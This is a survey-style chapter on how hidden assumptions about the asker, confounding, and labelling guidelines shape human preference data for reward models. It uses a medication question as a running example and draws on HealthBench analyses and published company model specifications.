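Developers can also learn more without repeating a question, for example by offering three answers instead of two. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2024) studies what a developer can learn from one choice per person. Suppose half of people strongly prefer longer answers and half strongly prefer shorter ones. Any two answers of different lengths then split the vote evenly, just as they would if nobody cared about length. But if each person chooses among a long, a medium and a short answer, almost nobody picks the medium one, whereas indifferent people would pick it a third of the time.

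Chidambaram and colleagues use an existing theorem from economics to show that choices among three answers, which they call "ternary preferences", reveal the whole distribution of preferences if there are enough people and the answers are sufficiently varied. In *TODO*, Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) use the same term for a choice between two answers with a tie allowed, and extend the Bradley-Terry model to learn from the ties.

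The practical gain was modest. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated people with three personalities, two of them exact opposites, and trained a group of language models to cover them. When the simulated people chose among three options instead of two, the best model's accuracy rose from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposite personalities and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other. Accuracy for the third personality fell slightly, from 65.1% to 63.4%. Training with the personalities known in advance reached 71–77%.

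Having labellers choose among three answers helps with hidden context because each labeller responds only once, so it doesn't matter whether they would picture the same user next time. However, the theorem requires people's preferences to be independent of the answers they see. A technical answer may make a labeller think of a clinician, violating that condition. The method also wouldn't identify the groups it found as laypeople and clinicians.

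Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, showed that knowing which labels came from the same person helps, even if the questions were different. They train a model to predict how likely one person is to make any two given choices. The model can then estimate how much people would differ on a single comparison, which asking the same person twice measures directly. They use this estimate to correct direct preference optimisation, which otherwise treats a divided group as one average labeller. In a small simulation with three types of user, the corrected method, unlike the standard one, favoured the answers with the highest average value.

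The correction is an approximation that works better for modest differences than for those in the medicine question, where A is worth 2 more to a layperson and 9 less to a clinician. It also depends on a labeller's reasons carrying over between questions. A taste for technical prose probably carries over, but someone who pictured a clinician for the ibuprofen question may picture a student for the next one.

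With much richer data, Shirali and colleagues can in theory recover the average value exactly. They collect a label from every type of user on each comparison and train only on the comparisons where all the labels agree. This works if each person follows the Bradley-Terry formula, because the odds that everyone chooses A rather than everyone choosing B then depend on the sum of their value differences. In a test on HH-RLHF prompts, with three simulated types of user who preferred long, short or medium-length text, the reward model's agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9%.

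Keeping only unanimous votes discards most comparisons. Suppose four labellers on a panel picture a layperson and one pictures a clinician. Their value differences add up to 4 × 2 − 9 = −1, so a unanimous vote for B is about 2.7 times as likely as one for A, which correctly reflects B's higher average value. But the panel would be unanimous only about once in 3,600 attempts, and only because labellers sometimes choose the answer that is worse for the person they pictured. Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three types, any training loss of this direct kind that recovers the average must discard the disagreements. They suggest a more practical alternative, which is to train a separate reward model for each type and average the scores. For the medicine question, that requires knowing whether each labeller was judging for a layperson or a clinician.

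## Medical experts and laypeople who judge their own questions

When labellers disagree because they picture different askers, developers can record who is asking and give that fact to the reward model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that this can fail when the people choosing between the answers also wrote the questions. Developers often collect preferences this way, by having a user type a question, see two answers and pick one. Nobody has to guess who is asking, but the user's situation affects the question as well as the choice.

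Medical expertise is one example. Experts tend to ask about niche topics, and a language model tends to answer such questions with a lot of jargon. Experts are also more likely to prefer those answers. Expertise therefore affects both the answers on offer, through the question, and which answer wins. We can't tell from the records whether technical answers do well on technical questions because the questions call for them or because experts wrote most of the questions.

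Statisticians call expertise a confounder here, because it affects both which comparisons people see and how they judge them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar borrow the idea from studies of medical treatments, where a new drug that works can look harmful if doctors give it mainly to their sickest patients. In their framework, the question and its two answers are the treatment, and the person's choice is the outcome. Researchers see how each person judged the comparison they got, but not how that person would have judged a different one.

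A drug study can correct for illness by comparing equally sick patients, and a reward model can correct for expertise by learning experts' and laypeople's choices separately. Both corrections need overlap, meaning every kind of person has some chance of getting every kind of treatment. If every very sick patient took the drug, there would be no equally sick patients without it to compare them with. Language is too varied for every person to see every text, but Kobalczyk and van der Schaar proved that overlap in the features that drive people's choices is enough. These features might include how technical the wording is.

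### One question in two wordings

Suppose that 90% of laypeople ask the ibuprofen question in everyday words and 90% of clinicians ask it in technical ones. Everyone then picks the answer that is more useful to them. Of 1,000 askers:

| Who is asking | Everyday wording | Technical wording |
|---|---|---|
| Layperson | 720 | 80 |
| Clinician | 20 | 180 |

A reward model given only the wording would be trained on data in which 97% of votes go to the plain answer after an everyday question and 69% go to the technical answer after a technical question. A chatbot that followed those majorities would give 900 of the 1,000 people the answer they prefer, compared with 800 if it always gave the plain answer. The link between expertise and wording is useful as long as future users resemble past ones.

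A question's wording stops being a useful clue to who is asking if, say, a hospital installs the chatbot and busy doctors type in everyday words. Recording each asker's job helps then, because the data include 20 clinicians who used everyday words, and all of them chose the technical answer. But if every clinician had used technical wording and every layperson everyday wording, a rule that gives technical answers to clinicians would fit the data as well as one that gives them to anyone who asks a technical question. The two rules differ only for clinicians who use everyday wording and laypeople who use technical wording, and the data would include neither group. A reward model given the asker's job could therefore still score the answers to a doctor's question wrongly.

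If everyone in the data who had an emergency also sounded alarmed, a reward model could also learn to favour urgent advice for people who sound alarmed. It might then fail to favour urgent advice for someone who calmly describes a heart attack as indigestion.

### Reward models that knew the objective

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar had no medical data for their experiment. They instead used the version of HH-RLHF with GPT-3.5 labels added by Siththaranjan and colleagues. The labelling objective (helpfulness or harmlessness) stood in for expertise, and the prompt type (which half of the dataset the prompt came from) stood in for wording.

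A parameter ρ set the share of training examples in which the objective matched the type of prompt. At ρ = 1, as in the original dataset, only the helpfulness labellers judged the mostly innocent requests and only the harmlessness labellers judged the mostly provocative ones. At ρ = 0.5, the objective was unrelated to the type of prompt. The researchers made six training sets of 30,000 comparisons, with equal numbers for each objective.

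Every reward model received the objective but not the type of prompt. Each was a small network that worked from a numerical summary of the text produced by Llama-3-8B. The researchers compared three designs:

- The Base model treats the objective as one more input alongside the text.
- The Multihead model first converts the text into a shared internal representation without using the objective. It then has two separate output networks, one for each objective.
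- The Adversarial model adds a third network to the Multihead design, which tries to guess the objective from the shared representation. Training rewards the rest of the model for making this guess fail, so that the representation carries less information about the type of prompt.

The table gives accuracy on new comparisons, averaged over five training runs. Mismatched comparisons use the objective that is rare or absent in training for that type of prompt.

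| ρ | Mismatched: Base | Multihead | Adversarial | Matched: Base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| 0.6 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 61.3% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
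| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% |

With no overlap, all three models did only a little better than guessing on mismatched comparisons, even though they were given the objective. The more elaborate designs helped only when the training data included some mismatched examples.

A developer could easily miss this problem because accuracy on matched comparisons rose with ρ. A test on data collected in the usual way would therefore make the worst training set look like one of the best.

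A few mismatched examples can help a lot, though. At ρ = 0.9, 3,000 of the 30,000 examples are mismatched. These raised the Adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched comparisons by 5.4 percentage points, more than half its gain from 15,000 mismatched examples. The Base model gained only 1 point from the same 3,000.

Some of these gains may come from learning patterns in GPT-3.5's labels. GPT-3.5 labelled the mismatched comparisons, so the models trained on its labels only when ρ was below 1. Adversarial training could also do harm by hiding the type of question from the model, because the type often should affect what counts as a good answer. A question about a dose, for example, needs a number. Accuracy on matched comparisons didn't fall in this experiment, but it might in medicine.

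Poor overlap is also a problem when everyone has the same objective. In a second experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of scored answers. They chose the better answer in each pair with a formula that weighted truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. The training labels recorded only which answer won. In some training sets, the more truthful answer nearly always followed instructions better too. On test pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, accuracy fell from 64.5% when the two qualities were uncorrelated in training to 57.8% when their correlation was 0.9. On pairs like those in training, it fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63.

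### The same question for different askers

People should judge the same question and answers under different contexts, including combinations that rarely occur naturally. For Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, the gold standard is to assign comparisons at random across a representative population. They also suggest asking people for their reasons and generating pairs of answers that differ in only one respect.

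Random assignment, however, brings back the guesswork that letting users judge their own questions had removed, because a clinician who judges a stranger's question has to decide whether to choose for a clinician or for the stranger. Labellers should therefore be told who is asking. They could judge the two ibuprofen answers once for a nurse on a ward and once for a patient with no medical training, with the question worded identically. Pairs of judgements in which the verdict reverses would separate the effect of the asker from the effect of the wording.

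Knowing a labeller's profession is a poor substitute for being told who is asking. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to patient-style questions. ChatGPT answers that physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand, but laypeople tended to trust Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them as more accurate. The groups are small, but the results suggest that experts' and patients' preferences don't always conflict.

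*Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) reports a starker contrast for answers written by physicians. Experts gave them 5.0 for accuracy, style and precision, while patients gave them average ratings between 2.1 and 2.5 for trust, comprehensibility and emotional tone. But the two groups rated different qualities, so this isn't a preference reversal.

Clinicians' choices don't necessarily reflect medical judgement either. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) analysed 5,146 comparisons and attributed 48% of the explained variation in clinicians' preferences to accuracy and harmlessness, and the other 52% to length, clarity and completeness. This division is debatable, since a more complete answer can also be safer.

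### How HealthBench handles missing facts

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, avoids some of these problems by having physicians write down what a good answer should do. It has 5,000 health conversations and, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 48,562 grading criteria written by 262 physicians. Each criterion adds or subtracts up to 10 points, and an AI grader decides which ones an answer meets. The points let a physician mark a missed emergency as far worse than a clumsy phrase, which a choice between two answers can't express.

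Three of HealthBench's seven themes, described in *Medmarks* (2026), concern facts about the user. For expertise-tailored communication, an answer should use terms and complexity suited to a clinician or a layperson. For context seeking, the model should notice that key information is missing and ask for whatever would help most. For emergency referrals, it should recognise an emergency and recommend the right care. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) points out that sending people to hospital unnecessarily is also an error, because it can burden the health system.

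Whether a case is an emergency can depend on facts the user hasn't given. *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage* (You, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used 453 emergency conversations that physicians had sorted by majority vote into 139 emergencies, 134 non-emergencies and 180 conditional cases. For a conditional case, HealthBench accepts an answer that either asks for the crucial facts or explains when the user needs urgent care. The chatbot can give the explanation without knowing who is asking, but that answer is longer and the user has to work out which part applies.

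Missing facts matter well beyond the context-seeking theme. For *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026), researchers used an AI model to search for English conversations whose criteria call for more clinical information. Only 312 of the 1,498 conversations they kept belonged to that theme.

### What current models get right

Models have become much better at urgent cases. In 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o had an error rate of 20.6% on high-stakes HealthBench conversations, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5-thinking. Conditional cases are harder. You et al. asked five models to classify the 453 emergency conversations, using a slightly narrower definition of "conditional" than HealthBench's. The most accurate model overall, OpenAI's GPT Sol, recognised 76% of the conditional cases and mistook three of the 134 non-emergencies for emergencies.

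The models did much worse when they had to choose between asking for information and recommending a level of care. On CARE-Bench, a set of medical cases revealed in stages, 37 of 135 test points lacked the information needed for a recommendation. GPT Sol chose to ask at ten of those 37, and no other model did so at more than four. Separately, You and colleagues asked Jev, a model built to give probabilities for decisions, whether the information was sufficient. It flagged 36 of the 37 as insufficient, but also wrongly flagged 54 of the other 98. The team had turned off or minimised the models' step-by-step reasoning, so these results may understate what the models can do.

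Recent scores for individual themes come mostly from less capable systems. *MedPsy* (2026), which used a different AI grader from OpenAI's, reports that a small medical model scored 82 out of 100 on emergencies and 79 on expertise-tailored communication. On a harder subset, it scored 62 and 55. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports that the AI summaries in Google's search results scored 62 on emergencies, 39 on expertise-tailored communication and 35 on context seeking. Its scores count only accuracy and completeness, so they don't show whether a summary suited its reader.

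OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports only overall scores for leading models. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.3 on HealthBench, 1.3 points above GPT-5.6 Sol. Both scored 95.5 on a version limited to 34 criteria that several physicians had validated. OpenAI thinks HealthBench is "approaching a noise ceiling" for the best models and recommends HealthBench Professional instead. The user in HealthBench Professional is always a clinician, so graders don't have to assume whether the user is one. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that compares medical benchmarks, also dropped HealthBench because it no longer separated models well. On HealthBench Professional, the project's ten top-ranked models had a median score of 69 for patient communication and 56 for clinical decision-making.

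### Disputed medicine and missing facts about the patient

A noise ceiling is the level above which scores mostly reflect disagreement among the human graders. OpenAI's original HealthBench analysis found that physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) looks for the causes of this disagreement in 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. Each judgement recorded whether an answer met one of the 34 criteria, and two physicians usually judged each case.

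The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, so two physicians who answered at random at that rate would have disagreed in only about 35% of cases. The physicians disagreed most in the context-seeking theme (30.0%), where a chatbot needs to decide whether to ask for more information, followed by emergency referrals (25.8%).

Differences in strictness between physicians explain little of this. The physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in judgements, and the criterion being applied for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% was specific to individual cases. Some of that may be physicians' inconsistency with themselves, which can't be measured here because no physician judged the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists repeated their own diagnosis for only 53% of breast biopsies showing atypia, a borderline abnormality.

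For some of the conversations, physicians had separately recorded whether there was any uncertainty and whether more information could reduce it. Borgohain and Mariathas used these tags to compare disagreement rates:

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Some that more information could reduce | 3,420 | 28.0% |

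The last two rows correspond to different kinds of dispute. Two physicians may disagree about whether two days of ibuprofen are safe for a healthy adult on lisinopril, which is a dispute about medicine that more detail about the patient won't settle. Or they may agree about the drugs while one pictures a healthy 40-year-old and the other an 80-year-old with failing kidneys, in which case one fact about the patient would settle the dispute. In HealthBench, physicians disagreed more where such facts were missing or the wording was ambiguous, but not where the medicine itself was uncertain.

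Two physicians with opposite views about an unsettled treatment can still agree on whether an answer meets a criterion, because the criterion may require only that the answer state the uncertainty.

If missing information caused the whole difference, supplying it would lower the disagreement rate in the last row from 28.0% to about 13.2%. That would remove about 500 of the roughly 1,640 disagreements in the table, or 31%. Borgohain and Mariathas instead emphasise that the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Both figures can be right, because a tag can be linked to many disagreements and still predict poorly which cases will produce them.

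The 31% is probably too high, because the conversations that lacked information may also have differed in other ways, such as having vaguer criteria. Separate tags recorded whether there was enough context to answer. Physicians disagreed in 35.3% of cases without enough context and still disagreed in 25.8% of cases with enough.

An experiment could show how much the missing facts matter. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) describes a test of whether models notice when the second half of the user's last message has been removed. One group of physicians could grade an answer to the shortened message, and another could grade the same answer by the same criteria with the full message in view. Any drop in disagreement would then come from the restored facts.

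## Written guidelines that fix the context in advance

A developer can also fill in a missing fact by telling every labeller what to assume. For the ibuprofen question, it might be enough to tell them that the person asking is an adult with no medical training. Labellers would then have no reason to picture a nurse, and nearly all of them should choose the plain answer. Revolt had labellers explain their disagreements afterwards because it is hard to foresee every case. Guidelines instead set the assumptions before labelling begins, and detailed ones can make labellers agree much more often. The value of that agreement depends on who chose the assumptions and whether anyone can object to them.

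### An opinion or a ruling

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of collecting labels. In descriptive annotation, labellers give their own views, and the dataset works like a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one view that the developer has written down, whether or not they share it. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive data, while a social media company training a filter to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive data. Röttger and colleagues complain that most dataset makers never choose between the two, so their labels neither record a range of views nor consistently apply one.

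They compared the two approaches on 200 Twitter posts from an older hate-speech dataset. In that dataset, three people had split two to one on each post, with the majority calling 100 posts hateful and 100 not hateful. They recruited 60 people in the UK through Mechanical Turk, assigned them to three groups of 20, and had everyone label all 200 posts.

The descriptive group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The prescriptive group said whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and could open detailed guidelines defining them. A control group answered the same question as the prescriptive group but got only a short definition of hate speech as abuse that targets a protected group or someone for belonging to one.

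| Group | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The descriptive group's two figures imply that labellers would agree about 67% of the time by chance, so 73.9% agreement is a poor result. With the detailed guidelines, disagreement fell from about 26% to 6%.

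The control group is the most useful part of the design because it suggests that a vague rule leaves people applying their own views. Its members had a definition and a question about criteria, yet they agreed no more than people who gave their own opinions, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts divided their members. The researchers told only the prescriptive group to be objective and set personal feelings aside, so the detailed guidelines may not account for all of that group's higher agreement. Many labelling instructions for chatbots are closer to the control group's short definition than to the detailed guidelines, so a developer who tells labellers to pick the "more helpful" answer may be collecting opinions without meaning to.

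Röttger and colleagues chose posts that had already divided people, and balanced each group by gender to encourage disagreement. On ordinary posts there would be less disagreement to remove. They also tested only one set of guidelines, which defined what counts as hate speech. The answer to the ibuprofen question, however, depends on a fact about the asker, which even a very detailed definition of a good answer could leave unspecified.

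Guidelines do make a gap easier to notice. When labellers give their own opinions, a split may reflect a real difference of view or a mistake. When they must all apply one rule, Röttger and colleagues treat a split as a reason to act, because either someone misapplied the rule or the rule was inadequate. If labellers still split 80/20 on ibuprofen under a detailed guideline, its writers could see that they had forgotten to say who was asking, and add a sentence.

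### Examples that people copy

Guidelines usually include worked examples, and people can pick up more from an example than its writer intended. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, call this instruction bias. They studied 14 datasets for testing language models, most of them collections of questions written by crowd workers. For each, they identified the most common word pattern in the examples workers had seen, then searched for it in what the workers wrote.

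On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one dominant pattern, and about 60% of the collected items repeated it. In one dataset, questions of the form "What is the name" made up 36% of the examples in the instructions but 57% of the training questions and 60% of the test questions.

To check whether the pattern was just the natural way to ask such questions, the researchers had graduate students write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples in the instructions. The share beginning with "how long" was 68% with examples and 38% without. For "What is the name", the shares were 32% and 8%. Only ten people took part, but the effect was large on both tasks.

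The bias also affected models. Parmar and colleagues trained some models only on questions that followed the dominant pattern, then tested them on questions with and without it. On the six datasets where they tried two sizes of the language model T5, the smaller model scored about 9 points lower on questions without the pattern, and the larger one about 4 points lower. Most test questions also followed the pattern, so an ordinary test score would have hidden much of this weakness.

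These workers wrote questions rather than choosing between answers, so the result applies to preference labels only by analogy. The analogy is still worrying, because if every worked example in a guideline shows an anxious patient, labellers may start to read every medical question as a patient's, although nobody wrote that rule down. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random sample from a large and varied pool of examples. For preference labels, that pool should include different kinds of asker.

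### The InstructGPT instructions

Ouyang and colleagues published some of the instructions they gave labellers for their InstructGPT models. The 2022 document is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows in detail how a developer can fix part of the context and leave the rest open. The published excerpt is from the final evaluation of the models. The labellers who produced the training data were given a different priority.

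Labellers saw a user's task and several outputs, and had to judge whether each output was helpful, truthful and harmless. A helpful output answered the question the user meant to ask, even if the user had asked it badly. It took account of users in other countries, for whom "football" may not mean the American game. It could ask for clarification if an instruction was too confusing.

OpenAI also told labellers to penalise outputs that included invented context. For example, an email reply written on the user's behalf should not claim that the user was busy this week. But a letter to Socrates could include any invented details it needed, since the task implied that invention was allowed.

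Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to usually put truthfulness and harmlessness before helpfulness. Labellers could put helpfulness first only if one output was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was outside high-stakes areas such as loans, therapy, medicine and law. If two outputs were similarly helpful but flawed in different ways, labellers were to rank lower the one more likely to harm the end user, or call a tie if the task did not make clear which that was. In borderline cases, they were to consider which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them.

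That question specifies where the answer will appear, but puts the labeller in the asker's place. On the ibuprofen question, a labeller with no medical training would pick the plain answer, while a labeller who is a nurse could follow the same instruction and pick the technical one. The warning against invented context may not help, because it covers assumptions in the output, not the labeller's own assumption that the asker is a nurse. Labellers marked 7.9% of the prompts in the reward model's training set as ambiguous, but they might not mark "Is ibuprofen safe with lisinopril?" because its wording is clear.

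During training, but not evaluation, labellers put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The same labeller could therefore rank the same two outputs in opposite orders in training and in evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues explained that putting harmlessness first in training would require decisions about when a model should refuse, which they left to later work. They expected different applications to need different settings because their risks differ.

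A second set of labellers who had not taken the screening test, but came from the same suppliers, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened labellers who produced the training data. This is a little surprising, because the screening partly measured agreement with the researchers. Every group had instructions, so we can't tell from these figures how much the instructions helped.

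### More recent instructions

Guidelines from 2025 and 2026 differ in how much they prescribe. For *PLLuM* (2025), a project to build Polish language models, labellers had a calibration phase with individual feedback and group discussions. Only those who agreed closely enough with expert labels could go on to the actual labelling. A labeller who kept thinking of unusual askers might fail such a test, depending on what the experts had assumed.

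*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes a looser approach. Sixteen labellers compared long research reports on four dimensions, but the researchers set no weights for the dimensions because they wanted to learn how people trade them off. Each labeller had to pick a winner and write one to three sentences giving the main reason. They could mark their confidence as low, which sent the pair back for relabelling. A written reason could reveal that a labeller had pictured an expert reader, but only if they were aware of doing so.

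In *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), labellers compared ideas for images on one dimension at a time. They could call a tie only if there was no stable winner they could explain, not just because they were unsure. They could also flag a record for review and add a note, which kept ties separate from problems with the item. For usefulness, they preferred the idea that better fitted the brief, including its stated audience. The brief therefore gave labellers a shared reader to judge for, which the ibuprofen question does not.

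In the training data for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), each comparison came with its own labelling guideline and notes on the type of task, how objective and how controversial it was, and which qualities a good answer should have. AI labellers received the same kind of guidance as human ones. This could handle the medicine question well, because a developer could specify a layperson for one comparison and a clinician for the next, but a person or model would still have to notice that the asker matters.

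### When a developer may decide

A developer who writes "assume a layperson" overrules any labeller who would have assumed a clinician. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) says that whether this is legitimate depends on the labellers' role, and describes three possible roles. Labellers may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority of their own, as a representative sample of the public whose decisions the designers agree to respect.

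| Role | Typical question to a labeller | Agreement between labellers as a check |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | Which answer best fits company policy? | Useful |
| Evidence about facts | Is this true, given what you know? | Useful |
| Evidence about people's views | Would the community find this offensive? | Misleading |
| Authority | Should the system be able to produce this? | Misleading |

If labellers only extend the designers' judgement, the designers can overrule them whenever they disagree. If labellers supply evidence, overruling them without a reason discards information. If they have authority, the designers have given up the right to overrule them on the basis of disagreement alone. Coyne thinks authority requires a random or representative group, so a lone contractor doesn't have it.

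Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They wrote the instructions, answered labellers' questions in a shared chat and screened applicants for agreement with their own judgements. But telling labellers to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" doesn't make clear whose idea of helpfulness counts. Some labellers may try to follow company policy while others use their own standards, and Coyne suggests this confusion may partly explain the low agreement in much RLHF work. Nobody has tested that explanation directly, though the control group's low agreement in the hate-speech experiment is consistent with it.

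By contrast, Anthropic's 2022 paper "Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" mostly let crowd workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Coyne reads this as an evidence model. It would be inconsistent to collect labels this way and then remove people for disagreeing with the designers. It would also be misleading to present a model as reflecting the public's judgement when the designers had made the decisions, since this could seem to shift responsibility for any harm away from the designers.

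Coyne recommends splitting labelling into separate dimensions and choosing the labellers' role in each. Designers should mostly decide style. Judging offensiveness requires evidence about what people think, while a representative group should have the authority to decide whether a chatbot takes sides in a political controversy. Designers have no advantage over labellers on Coyne's example of a factual question, whether a model has a medication dose right.

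The medicine question splits in the same way. People who know the evidence should judge whether taking ibuprofen with lisinopril raises the risk of kidney damage, while the choice between a warm and a brisk tone is a matter of style. Who is asking is also a factual question, but labellers are badly placed to answer it. If the developer knows that only hospital staff can log in, it can tell labellers to assume the user is a clinician. For a public chatbot with a mixed audience, telling labellers to assume a layperson is a policy for dealing with not knowing who is asking, and the developer should defend it as a policy.

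Coyne acknowledges that this approach still requires someone to decide how much each dimension counts when they conflict. The designers, experts or the public could make that decision. Splitting an answer's quality into correctness and clarity also doesn't specify who the answer should be clear to.

### Company rules for a user nobody can identify

The largest developers publish rules for how their models should behave. These rules can also serve as labelling instructions when an AI labeller compares two answers. They include policies for handling a user whose circumstances are unknown, a problem that Ouyang and colleagues' labellers had to solve by guessing.

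The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and a model that deletes all the files (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid such mistakes, a model should work out which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. This test is sensible for answers as well as actions. It may be worth asking about the user's job before answering a question about ibuprofen, but it would waste time if the user had asked for the capital of France.

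The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. A new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's view of what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI also removed most of its detailed style rules so that style can depend more on users' preferences, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

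Under these rules, a chatbot that remembers a user's night shifts on a hospital ward has some reason to give the technical answer about ibuprofen. That could still be the wrong choice, because a nurse may be asking on behalf of an elderly parent and want something to read aloud. The chatbot's memory is evidence about the user, but it has to judge from the rest of the conversation whether the answer is for the user or someone else.

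Claude usually can't verify who it is talking to, so when there is little or no such evidence, Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) suggests that it imagine the full range of people who might plausibly send a message in that context and consider which way of responding would be best overall. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Others are fine to answer even if most senders mean harm, because they could do little damage.

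This is closer to expected utility than to a vote, so with the values used earlier it would favour the technical answer, at 5.2, over the plain one, at 5.0. A longer answer that starts with plain advice and then adds the technical details could beat both. If it is worth 5 to a layperson and 8 to a clinician, its average is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.6, still well short of the 6.8 from knowing who is asking.

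By default, Anthropic wants Claude to treat a user as a fairly trusted adult member of the public. Context can change this. In one of Anthropic's examples, which is close to the medicine question, Claude may give more leeway on maximum doses if it has good evidence that the user is a doctor, while remembering that people sometimes pose as doctors. Anthropic also notes that on long tasks Claude does alone, waiting for a person's reply can take a lot of time, so it wants Claude to find ways to ask while continuing to work. It wants Claude to be most willing to pause before an action that could be destructive.

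Both companies therefore treat asking as having a downside, and both rely heavily on judgement. Their examples matter for that reason, as they did with the crowd workers who copied patterns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. An example in which the user uses one technical term and gives no other sign of their expertise would be more useful than one in which they mentioned being a pharmacist in the previous message.

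Publishing a rule also doesn't ensure that models follow it. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's caution that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". Anthropic likewise warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution.

### Agreement that hides a disagreement

One objection to fixing the context is that labellers may agree only because the developer has stopped them from expressing a disagreement that still exists among users. On the medicine question, two random labellers agree 68% of the time when they picture askers in realistic proportions. If the developer tells them all to assume a layperson, they agree 100% of the time. The chatbot still gives the plain answer, which is still worth only 1 to a clinician, but the training data no longer contain any sign of a problem. Bradley-Terry training would also make the reward model more confident, because a unanimous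 vote pushes the two scores as far apart as the training allows, whereas an 80/20 vote produces a gap of 1.39.

Telling every labeller to assume the user is a clinician would also produce 100% agreement, but with everyone preferring the technical answer. High agreement shows that labellers could understand and apply a rule, but it isn't evidence that the rule was good.

Filtering can have the same effect. *BenchPreS* (2026), which tests whether models know when to apply a user's remembered preferences, had three labellers judge each case and kept only the cases on which all three agreed. It dropped cases such as an unusual formatting style in a formal message, which some labellers found easier to read and others found inappropriate. This makes sense for a test that needs clear answers, but a model could do very well on it and still handle badly the cases on which people disagree.

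Röttger and colleagues reply, with good reason, that a written rule is visible. People can read a guideline, object to it and change it, whereas a labeller's unstated assumption affects the data without anyone knowing. A pharmacist who sees "assume the asker has no medical training" can point out that clinicians use the chatbot too, but couldn't raise that objection from a spreadsheet of chosen and rejected answers, because the assumption isn't written there.

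Companies revise their rules. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four updates to the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. The first included changes based on public input, and later ones added principles for teenage users and clarified how models should handle false premises. In earlier pilot studies, about 1,000 people had reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules for OpenAI. It is unclear from these updates how often an outsider's objection led to a change. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz asks how and when Anthropic will amend that document.

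The reply works only if people can see the rule that labellers used. The instructions a contractor receives are a separate document from a public statement of how a model should behave. Röttger and colleagues mention that Facebook's content guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages and became public because a whistleblower shared them. The critics also need to include the people the rule gets wrong. Röttger and colleagues warn that choosing one belief to encode can disregard minority views if marginalised people have no part in the choice.

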